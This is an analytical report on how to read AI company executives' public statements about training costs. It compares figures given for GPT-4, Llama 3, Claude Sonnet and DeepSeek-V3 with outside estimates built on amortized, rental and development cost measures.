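# AI company executives' public statements about training costs as evidence

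## What a training cost figure measures and how outsiders estimate one

Training is the stage of building an AI model in which computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. Developers seldom publish what they paid. Most public dollar figures come from their executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who mention them in interviews, in talks and to investors. Journalists and researchers quote these figures as data.

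Researchers who compare an executive's figure with their own estimates have to guess what the speaker was counting. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) built a detailed model of training costs and compared its trend line with Amodei's remark that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year. They took the remark to imply an amortized cost, meaning the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up. They found that buying the hardware costs ten to a hundred times as much as this amortized cost, so if Amodei had meant the purchase price, the same billion would describe a run that much smaller.

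### One run under several measures

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 AI chips for 100 days. The chips may be GPUs, like those Nvidia sells, or TPUs, which Google designs for itself. The run uses 24 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Suppose also that each chip rents for $2 an hour, or costs $40,000 to buy, including its share of the server and the network between servers. This is the final training run, which produces the model the company releases; earlier experiments are separate.

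| Measure | What it counts | The invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | The share of the hardware's value used up during the run, usually with energy added | About $35 million before energy |
| Rental cost | Chip-hours multiplied by a market price per hour | $48 million |
| Development cost | The final run plus experiments, failed runs and research staff | $96 million in rental if experiments double the compute, before salaries |
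| Acquisition cost | The full price of the chips, servers and networking | $400 million |
| Total compute spending | All the computing a company pays for in a period, including serving customers | Depends on the company, not on the run |

The $400 million is more than eleven times the $35 million, for the same chips doing the same work. When the run ends, the company still has its 10,000 chips and can use them for the next model, so charging their full price to the first model overstates what it consumed. But a newcomer who wants to repeat the run on its own hardware needs the full $400 million up front. Cottier and colleagues therefore recommend acquisition cost for questions about barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortized cost for the economics of training and running models over a longer period.

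Amortized and rental cost are closer to each other because both count only the time the run takes. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a shorter account of the same work, point out that the hourly price of a rented chip already covers electricity and networking. It also includes the chip owner's profit, which a developer with its own chips does not pay. Which measure is closer to a developer's actual spending therefore depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and the companies that develop them, OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, so the rental figure fits it better. For Google, which trains on its own TPUs, a rental figure overstates the cost.

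Development cost also includes work the public never sees, such as small trials of a new design, failed training runs, and tests and adjustments before release. In the invented example, this work uses another 24 million chip-hours, which doubles the rental bill from $48 million to $96 million. An executive who says the model cost $96 million and a rival who says it cost $48 million could both be telling the truth.

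Total compute spending covers a year rather than a single model. It includes research that leads to no product and inference, the computing that answers customers' requests. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI divided the company's 2025 expenses into $4.1 billion for research and development computing, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Such totals also depend on accounting choices. Press reports put OpenAI's research computing for 2024 at $1 billion, a figure that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion of spending.

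### How Cottier and colleagues priced a run in 2024

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated the training costs of 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They started with the price of the hardware and calculated how much of that price the training run used up.

**The purchase price.** For each GPU, the team took the earliest known price, multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplied again by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers. Nvidia's A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. With its specific server multiplier of 1.66, an A100 in a cluster cost about $30,600, twice the price of the GPU alone. Because Google has never sold TPUs, the team estimated their price as the geometric mean of what a TPU costs to make and what a GPU of equal performance would sell for. For the fourth-generation TPU, those two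 estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, so the resulting $5,200 is quite uncertain.

**The loss of value before the run.** Hardware loses value as better hardware comes on the market. Earlier research had found that the performance a dollar buys in a GPU improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and Cottier and colleagues used that rate for depreciation:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

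A chip therefore keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. This rate is based on how fast new chips improve, not on second-hand prices.

**The loss of value during the run.** The run then bears the depreciation that falls within it:

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The hypothetical run uses 24 million chip-hours, which is about 2,740 chip-years at 8,760 hours per year. The chips lose value at an annual rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.322, so at $40,000 per chip the run costs $35.3 million. If the company had bought the chips a year before the run began, the run would cost only $25.6 million, because the chips would already have lost more than a quarter of their value on other work.

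The formula approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact version gives $33.8 million for the invented run. The team accepted the small error because outsiders can often work out a run's chip-hours even when they cannot establish the number of chips or the number of days.

**Energy.** To the hardware they added electricity:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × data center overhead × chip-hours

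The rated power includes the chip's share of its server. The team estimates that during training, GPUs draw about 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%. Cooling and power distribution multiply electricity use by 1.1 at the largest cloud companies and by 1.25 elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, lists a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts. The invented run would use about 25 million kilowatt-hours on such chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $2 million, which brings the amortized total to about $37 million.

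Cottier and colleagues also priced most of the models by rental as a cross-check, multiplying chip-hours by a historical cloud price. They used the rate for a three-year commitment even where the developer had probably committed for a shorter period, because quotes from cloud providers showed that negotiated prices can be far below public ones. The rental estimates were about twice as high as the amortized ones on average. (In the invented run the ratio is only 1.3, because the chips are new and $2 is a low price for those years.) The two methods gave similar growth rates, with costs multiplying by 2.4 a year since 2016 under one and 2.5 under the other, so the trend is much more secure than the level of any single estimate.

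#### From the final run to the whole development

The team also estimated the development cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factthat allows for experiments and failures, with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. In the invented case, the rental bill would then range from $58 million to $192 million.

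The evidence behind the factor is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described alongside the large one add at least 14% to its compute. Smaller models took about 63% of the compute that went into BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and one published estimate for Meta as a whole gave a 1:2 ratio of experimentation to training. The upper end of 4 assumes that a developer might need several large trial runs first. All of this evidence dates from 2022 or before, and company accounts since then suggest that 4 may be too low a ceiling. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of this spending at three companies, though the spending also covers research not tied to a particular model.

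The team used the contributor lists in each model's paper and public data on pay to estimate that pay for research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, or 19% to 33% without stock. If the shares that include stock held for the hypothetical run, and experiments doubled its compute, the full development cost on the amortized basis would be between $105 million and $146 million. The method leaves out the data center building, purchases of training data, interest on hardware loans, and pay for the staff who run the machines.

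#### How far off it can be

Only two models allowed a comparison with costs that their developers had disclosed. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. The whole BLOOM project cost about $3 million. Its final run took 37% of the project's energy, and Cottier and colleagues inferred that the run cost about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million for it and the amortized method $0.8 to $0.9 million. The cost was therefore above both estimates for OPT-175B and between them for BLOOM. These results are respectable, but both models cost a couple of million dollars at most, and their developers were unusually open about their hardware, unlike the developers of the largest models.

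The team's error ranges are wider than these comparisons suggest. For models trained on GPUs, the true amortized cost should fall between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate in 90% of cases. For TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times. An outsider who estimated $37 million for the invented run would have to allow for anything from $11 million to about $150 million. The largest source of uncertainty is the number of chip-hours, which is uncertain by a factor of three. Acquisition cost is easier to estimate, within a factor of two either way for GPUs, because it does not depend on how long the run lasted.

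### What Epoch AI uses now

Epoch AI still uses the 2024 method for its database of AI models. The documentation defines the cost field as amortized hardware plus energy, in 2023 dollars, and the field has a value for 225 of 3,731 models. When Epoch analyses what companies spend, it uses rental prices instead, which suit the companies in question because they mostly rent their computing. MiniMax, one of the two Chinese developers that Denain and Wu examined, uses only cloud services for its research and development computing. A reader who compares one model's cost from the database with another's from an analysis of company spending may therefore find a twofold difference that comes from the methods rather than the models.

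Both methods are also complicated by chip rental prices, which did not move as people expected in 2024. An hour on an H100 cost about $3 in 2023 and fell to the low $2s through 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract reaching a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rising to $2.35 by March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The invented run would have cost $41 million at the October 2025 price. A year later, it would have cost $66 million by the transaction index and $85 million at the advertised rate.

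The turn in rental prices raises a more basic problem for the amortized method. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. The 2024 method would have written those chips down to between 38% and 52% of their purchase price. This does not prove the depreciation rate wrong, because rent is not resale value and a shortage may pass. But the two measures can move in opposite directions. When old chips hold their value, a training run uses up less of it, so the amortized cost falls while the rent for the same hours rises. The effect on the estimates is probably modest. When Cottier and colleagues tried a slower depreciation of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their cost estimates fell by 15% on average, though they did not try a rate near zero. The drop was limited because the chips start the run worth more but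 lose less value during it.

### From FLOP to dollars

Often nobody outside the company knows how many chip-hours a training run used. Outsiders then start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Large runs use on the order of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI describes several ways to estimate the compute used to train a model. If the developer has published the model's size and the quantity of training data, one can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six, the number of operations per parameter per token. If the hardware and the training time are public, one can multiply the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the share of that peak the run achieves, which is typically 30% to 50%. Both methods can be used for Meta's Llama 2-70B. Its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion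 tokens give 8.4 × 10^23 operations (FLOP) by the first method, and its 1.72 million GPU-hours give 7.7 × 10^23 by the second, a difference of less than 10%, according to the notes in Epoch AI's database. When a developer publishes too little for either method, outsiders have to infer the compute from the model's test scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is public.

Denain and Wu give the formula that turns the result into money:

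cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division yields chip-hours, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For chips of the H100 class they take a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization then needs about 94 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour it costs about $187 million. (Read backwards at the same utilization, the formula makes the invented run of 24 million chip-hours a matter of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.)

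The 30% utilization and $2 price are both uncertain. Denain and Wu judge the 10th and 90th percentiles to be 15% and 35% for utilization, and $1.50 and $3.00 for the price. The cheapest combination of these values gives a cost of about $120 million for the run, and the most expensive gives about $560 million. Because both inputs are rarely extreme at once, they draw random values for each many thousands of times and look at the spread of the results. If the two inputs vary independently, the median cost for 10^26 FLOP is about $260 million, and 80% of the draws fall between $150 million and $450 million.

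That middle figure is well above $187 million because Denain and Wu used a lower utilization range than Epoch AI usually does. They lowered it because the two Chinese developers in the study used the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. Their range therefore tends to overstate the cost of a run on H100s. At 50% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost $112 million.

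Two other inputs can change the estimate as much as these. Some developers train with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. For such models, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10^15, which lowers the estimate from $187 million to $122 million. Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. In this later stage of training, the model produces answers and learns from how they score, and utilization is low because the chips spend much of their time generating text. The study's main text puts utilization for this stage at 5% to 20% and its appendix at 1% to 10%, a difference that reflects how little outsiders know about it. If a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest ran at 30%, the estimate would rise from $187 million to $262 million.

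All of this assumes that the FLOP count is known. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. The best are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, the middle grade to within 10, and the lowest, "Speculative", to within 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest grade, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration. At that grade, a central estimate of $187 million is consistent with a cost anywhere from $6 million to $5.8 billion, and uncertainty about the hourly price matters little by comparison.

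Estimating cost from the number of chips and days of training avoids the need for a FLOP count, but it removes only some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI had satellite pictures of the Arizona data center where it thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, yet its inputs still ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives about $1.2 billion.

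An executive who has seen the invoice knows the cost far more accurately than outsiders can estimate it with any of these methods. Outsiders can detect a statement that is wrong by a factor of ten, but they can rarely determine whether a run cost $80 million or $120 million.

### Four questions for any statement

Anyone who wants to use an executive's figure as data has to settle four things about it.

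1. Which cost is it? The invented run has shown how far the answer can move a figure. Speakers seldom say, and the listener has to infer it from the context, as Cottier and colleagues did with Amodei's billion.
2. Which model does it describe? A figure may belong to one named model, to a family of them, to a run still under way or to an unnamed "next" model. Where a company built a new model on top of an older one, the older one's training may or may not be in the sum.
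3. Is it an exact figure or a bound? "More than" sets a floor and leaves the ceiling open. "A few tens of millions" is a range in words. When Anthropic's comments put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that range, Epoch AI could narrow the model's compute only to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a spread of nine times.
4. What could check it? The Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate cannot. Epoch AI derived it from the company's remark about cost, so turning it back into dollars and comparing the two would test the remark against itself. A real check has to start from something the executive did not say: chip-hours in a technical report, the size of a data center in a satellite picture, or the company's accounts.

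## Statements about finished models: GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Statements about finished models should be the easiest to check, because the training run is over, the company has paid for it, and outsiders have had time to collect evidence about the hardware. Altman has put a dollar figure on OpenAI's GPT-4, Zuckerberg on Meta's Llama 3, and Amodei on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None gave an exact number, and only Amodei said much about which costs he was counting.

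### GPT-4: an answer to someone else's number

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and on 13 April Altman spoke about it at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its cost was a side issue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), published the next day, covers his remarks on safety and on a call to pause AI development but does not mention cost.

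People had speculated that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and someone at the event asked Altman about it. Kundu reports in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Altman said it cost more than that and did not elaborate. The $100 million figure came from the speculation, and Altman said only that it was too low. His answer would be equally true if GPT-4 had cost $101 million or $500 million. He was in a position to know the cost, since OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, eight months earlier.

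Later accounts left out the question Altman was answering. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, describes Altman as "mentioning" a training cost of over $100 million, as if he had volunteered the number, and uses it to show how rising costs have shut universities out of building leading models. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, was more careful and wrote that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at more than $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, a blog essay about the money that larger models will need, also drops "more than" and gives GPT-4's cost as $100 million. The author warns at the start that all the numbers are very rough, and this one may come from the original speculation rather than from Altman.

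Dropping "more than" from Altman's figure affects any calculation that uses it. The essay puts the cost of GPT-3, the previous model, at $4 million, so a cost of $100 million for GPT-4 is a 25-fold increase. If GPT-4 cost $200 million, which is consistent with Altman's answer, the increase was 50-fold. Stanford HAI estimated both costs with the same method and got $4.3 million and $78 million, an 18-fold increase.

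That $78 million is an estimate of what the final training run would cost at cloud rental prices. It appears on the same page as Altman's "over $100 million", and Stanford HAI does not comment on the gap. Cottier and Rahman led the work behind the estimate. In their own paper, Cottier and colleagues give three other figures for GPT-4: $40 million for the final run in amortized hardware and energy, $90 million for the amortized hardware for the whole development, and $800 million to buy the hardware.

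The $90 million excludes energy and research staff. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost of the four models whose development the team studied. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, its full development cost was between $140 million and $190 million. Multiplying the $78 million rental figure by 2.2, the team's median factor for experiments and failed runs, gives a similar total of $172 million before salaries.

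| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 | Is it more than $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | No, short by a factor of 2.5 |
| Final run, rental | $78 million | No, short by about a fifth |
| Whole development, amortized hardware only | $90 million | No, but close |
| Whole development, rental, before salaries | $172 million | Yes |
| Whole development, amortized, with energy and staff | $140–190 million | Yes |
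| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Yes, by a factor of eight |

Development cost fits the statement most naturally. The purchase price also exceeds $100 million, but someone who was thinking of $800 million would probably not have said only "more" than $100 million. OpenAI is also unlikely to have paid the purchase price itself, since it relied on Microsoft's cloud.

The estimates for the final run are lower than Altman's answer, but not by enough to rule out that he meant the final run. The team's error range for GPT-4's amortized cost runs from $12 million to $160 million. If the errors are roughly log-normal, as the team assumed for most of its inputs, there is about a one in eight chance that the amortized cost was above $100 million. For the rental cost, the chance is about one in three, counting only the uncertainty in the chip-hours. An analyst who is convinced that Altman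 meant the final run therefore has grounds to raise the GPT-4 estimates, but not to accuse him of exaggerating.

Altman told the same audience that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, SiliconANGLE reported. Any fine-tuning and testing in those months is part of the cost of development, but it is unclear from his answer on cost whether he was including it.

Altman's remark establishes that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4 in total, whichever costs he had in mind. Quoting $40 million as "what GPT-4 cost" therefore leaves out more than half of the money. The remark is almost useless as evidence of the size of the final training run.

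### Llama 3: "hundreds of millions" against Meta's own hours

Zuckerberg's figure is vaguer than Altman's, but Meta has published much better evidence to test it with.

The occasion was the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the 405B. In Daily Maverick's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), a Bloomberg story that the South African site carried, Zuckerberg says that the Llama 3 models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" in computing power to train. Only the amount is in quotation marks. The part about computing power and training, which a reader needs in order to know what the money bought, is the reporter's paraphrase. (Zuckerberg did speak of "compute" in his own words a moment later, about future models.)

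The story also describes the amount in two ways, first as the cost of the "new model", Llama 3.1, and later as the cost of the Llama 3 models, which could include the versions Meta had released in April.

Meta (2024) published the chip-hours in the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a released model. The 405B took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Two smaller versions, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, took 7.0 million and 1.46 million hours, bringing the family's total to 39.3 million. The technology site Notebookcheck misreported that total as the training time of the 405B alone, overstating it by 27%.

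The reported chip-hours are consistent with other public figures for the run. Notebookcheck reported that the 405B model used up to 16,384 H100s and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Doing that much computation in 30.84 million chip-hours would require running the chips at about 35% of their peak speed, which is well within the usual range. It would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, which fits the "several months" in the Bloomberg story. All of these numbers presumably come from Meta, so their agreement shows that its account is internally consistent but doesn't prove it correct. Still, Meta had no obvious reason to publish a false count of chip-hours in a technical document, and the interview and the model card reached the public by separate routes.

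At $2 and $3 an hour, roughly the range of H100 rents in 2023 and 2024, the hours come to the following sums.

| What is counted | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 405B, final run | 30.84 million | $62 million | $93 million |
| All three Llama 3.1 models | 39.3 million | $79 million | $118 million |
| The same, plus the April versions if they took as long as their successors | 47.8 million | $96 million | $143 million |
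| The 405B with experiments, at the median factor of 2.2 | 67.8 million | $136 million | $204 million |
| The 405B with experiments, at the high factor of 4 | 123 million | $247 million | $370 million |

Read literally, "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million. The final training runs cost less than that at every rental price in this range, even with all three Llama 3.1 models combined. To reach $200 million, rent would have to be $5.09 per GPU-hour for the three models together, or $6.49 for the 405B alone.

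Rental prices also overstate the cost to Meta, which trained the model on servers of its own design. If a new chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the amortized method gives $58 million for all three models. Electricity adds about $3 million.

Zuckerberg's statement is true if he was including experiments, but only with a fairly high allowance for them. The 405B's cost reaches $200 million with a factor of 2.2 at $3 an hour, or 3.2 at $2. Meta's OPT-175B team reported a factor of about two, which would put the 405B's cost between $123 million and $185 million, but that factor dates from 2022 and may be too small for a 2024 model.

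Zuckerberg's statement is also true, by a wider margin, if he meant the purchase price of the hardware. At $40,000 each, 16,384 H100s cost $655 million, which fits his description of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. If this is what he meant, his figure is about seven to eleven times what it would have cost to rent the hardware for the 405B model's final training run.

One outside estimate is closer to Zuckerberg's figure than the cost calculated from Meta's own chip-hours. *AI costs drop 280 fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent*, a Tom's Hardware report on the 2025 edition of the Stanford index, gives $170 million for Meta's latest flagship model and $3 million for its predecessor. If the flagship is the 405B, the $170 million comes to $5.51 per chip-hour, roughly double the market rate. Since the hours are public, the difference probably comes from the hourly price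 used in the estimate. Zuckerberg's figure is slightly above the index's estimate, but two or three times the cost of the final run calculated from the model card's hours and market prices.

### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet: "a few $10M's"

Amodei's figure is lower than the other two, and he defines it more fully. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued against the idea that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train", and added that he would not give an exact number. The blogger Simon Willison, who quoted the passage, had not seen this detail shared before.

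In the essay, Amodei writes that AI companies own many more chips than they use to train their headline models. The extra chips go to research on the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to larger models that are not ready or "needed more than one try to get right". In a footnote on DeepSeek's $6 million, he separates the cost of training a specific model from the overall cost of research and development, which he says is much higher. He probably applied the same distinction to his own company. If so, the tens of millions cover the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but exclude the experiments, the abandoned attempts and the researchers' pay.

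Some people believed that Anthropic had used a larger, unreleased model to help train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which case part of the larger model's cost arguably counted towards Sonnet's. Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in any way.

Whether Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes reinforcement learning matters less than it would for a newer model. He describes spending on that stage as still small at every company, with $1 million enough for large gains, so including or excluding it would hardly change a figure in the tens of millions. He doesn't say whether the dollars are rent for the hardware or a share of its value, and that alone could change the figure by a factor of two.

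The figure he gives seems plausible for a mid-sized model from the first months of 2024, when he says Anthropic trained it. At $2 to $3 an hour, $30 million buys 10 to 15 million H100-hours, between a third and a half of what Meta used on the 405B model.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes the remark correctly as a cost of training, but the sentence before the quote presents it as what the model cost "to develop". For a model with a $30 million final run, the usual allowance for experiments would raise the computing cost to $66 million, and salaries would add more. The opposite error may have affected Llama 3, where a number that fits a broader measure of cost is presented as the cost of training.

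Anthropic gave a similar figure for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. When the model came out in February 2025, his post *A new generation of AIs* counted it among a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-4. In a note added to the post, Mollick reports that Anthropic then contacted him and said that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick revised the post and moved the model out of the new generation.

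Anthropic's two claims about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that it used less than 10^26 FLOP, are consistent. Even with cheap chips and good utilization, 10^26 FLOP on H100-class hardware costs more than $100 million, so a model that cost a few tens of millions must have used a good deal less. But both claims came from the same company on the same occasion, and Mollick doesn't name the person who made them. It is also unclear from the note whether Anthropic trained the model from scratch or built it on an existing one. If it did the latter and counted only the additional training, the model's full cost would be higher than the figure it gave.

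### When the estimate comes from the remark

To check Amodei's figure, an outsider would need an estimate of the compute used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has not published the chip-hours, so researchers have inferred the compute from Amodei's remark about its cost, as Epoch AI did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Converting such an estimate back into dollars can easily look like a real check. Suppose a researcher reads "a few $10M's" as $30 million and divides by $2 an hour to get 15 million chip-hours. H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, and the researcher enters this number in a table. Someone who has never read Amodei's essay later finds the number and reverses the calculation to estimate what the run would cost. At $2 an hour, the answer is exactly $30 million. At $3, it is $45 million, which may look even more persuasive because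 people expect independent estimates to differ a little.

The check would match Amodei's figure equally well even if the figure were wrong. If he had written $300 million, the table would list 1.6 × 10^26 operations and the check would give $300 million.

In his newsletter, Mollick first classified Claude 3.7 Sonnet using his own judgment as an outsider, but his revised classification relies on Anthropic's statement. Citing the revised classification as support for the company's figure would therefore count Anthropic as a source twice. An estimate based on the model's test scores would be independent of Anthropic's statement, but such estimates are too rough to distinguish $30 million from $90 million.

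The GPT-4 estimates are not circular in this way. Cottier and colleagues worked from developers' disclosures and credible press reports about hardware and training time, so their estimates can conflict with Altman's answer, and the lowest ones do. Stanford HAI's $78 million and the paper's $40 million support each other less than they seem to, because largely the same team produced both from the same kind of input, multiplied by different prices. If the reports about OpenAI's chips were wrong, both estimates would be wrong. Of the three models, Llama 3 has the best evidence, because Meta published its GPU hours for other purposes and anyone can multiply them by a price.

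Some dollar figures circulate without being based on any executive's statement about cost. For Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, Tom's Hardware notes that there was no official price and suggests that it could have cost $1 billion or more. The site also reports a claim that Grok-3 used ten times as many GPUs as Grok-2, and an estimate of $107 million for Grok-2. Ten times $107 million is $1.07 billion. If the $1 billion figure came from this calculation, it also assumes that both runs lasted equally long and used chips of the same price.

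### Can the three figures be compared?

The three statements put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, Llama 3 at hundreds of millions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. Taken at face value, they suggest a strange history in which Meta spent several times as much as OpenAI on a model of the same class, and Anthropic then built one for a fraction of what either had spent.

Most of the difference between the GPT-4 and Llama 3 figures disappears when both runs are costed the same way. At rental prices, GPT-4's final run comes to about $78 million and Llama 3 405B's to between $62 million and $93 million. On the amortized basis, GPT-4's comes to $40 million and the 405B's to about $48 million with electricity. These are equal within the error of the estimates. The gap between Altman's "more than $100 million" and Zuckerberg's "hundreds of millions" mostly reflects the question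 Altman was asked and what Zuckerberg was probably counting, rather than a difference between the two runs.

The cost gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other two models is more likely to be real, because Amodei's figure seems to describe the training of one model, and a few tens of millions of dollars is below the rental estimates for both of the others. But the others cost perhaps two or three times as much, not the ten times that a direct comparison of Amodei's and Zuckerberg's statements would suggest.

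Even when two models' costs are measured the same way, which one cost more can depend on the measure chosen. Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, cost $191 million by Stanford HAI's rental estimate, nearly two and a half times as much as GPT-4. It cost $30 million by the amortized estimate, which is less than GPT-4. The order reverses because Google trained it on its own TPUs, which are cheap for Google to make but expensive for anyone else to rent. Executives at Google and OpenAI could therefore each truthfully claim to have trained the cheaper model, if each used the estimate that favored their own.

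The choice of starting point also affects claims about the cost of later models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to chart the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date, and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The chart uses amortized costs, so the increase is from about $40 million to around $400 million. A reader who applied the tenfold growth to Altman's $100 million instead would conclude that the most expensive run now costs over a billion dollars.

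## DeepSeek's itemised figure and what rival executives said

Altman, Zuckerberg and Amodei each gave a rough amount without saying what it covered. DeepSeek, the developer Amodei was writing about, published a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that splits the cost of training its V3 model into three stages.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
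| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.576 million total is a hypothetical rental cost that nobody was billed. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so it multiplied its GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The total's four-digit precision comes from that multiplication.

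Right after the total, DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much that part contributed.) In post-training, DeepSeek also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1-series models. The table probably leaves out the cost of building that model, since the $10,000 listed for post-training seems far too little to include it.

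### Are the hours plausible?

Outsiders can check the chip-hours with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. For V3 that number is 37 billion, so the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, this is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, or 33% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high and utilization is about 17%. Both percentages are within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu consider likely. Pre-training would take 54 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek says it used, which is consistent with the company's report that it took less than two months.

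This check would expose only some false figures. If DeepSeek had needed ten times the reported hours for the same tokens, its chips would have been running at about 3% of their peak, which is hard to believe of a team whose paper is largely about efficient engineering. But if it had understated both the hours and the tokens by the same factor, the utilization would still come out at 33%. Amodei noted in a footnote to his essay that anyone can verify the size of the model, but not the number of tokens.

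Other developers' numbers make a large understatement by DeepSeek less likely. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering their own model, lists about 15 trillion training tokens and about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland. Its developers used H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s. Apertus took 1.9 times V3's computation and 2.2 times its chip-hours, so an unrelated team got slightly less computation from each chip-hour than DeepSeek reports.

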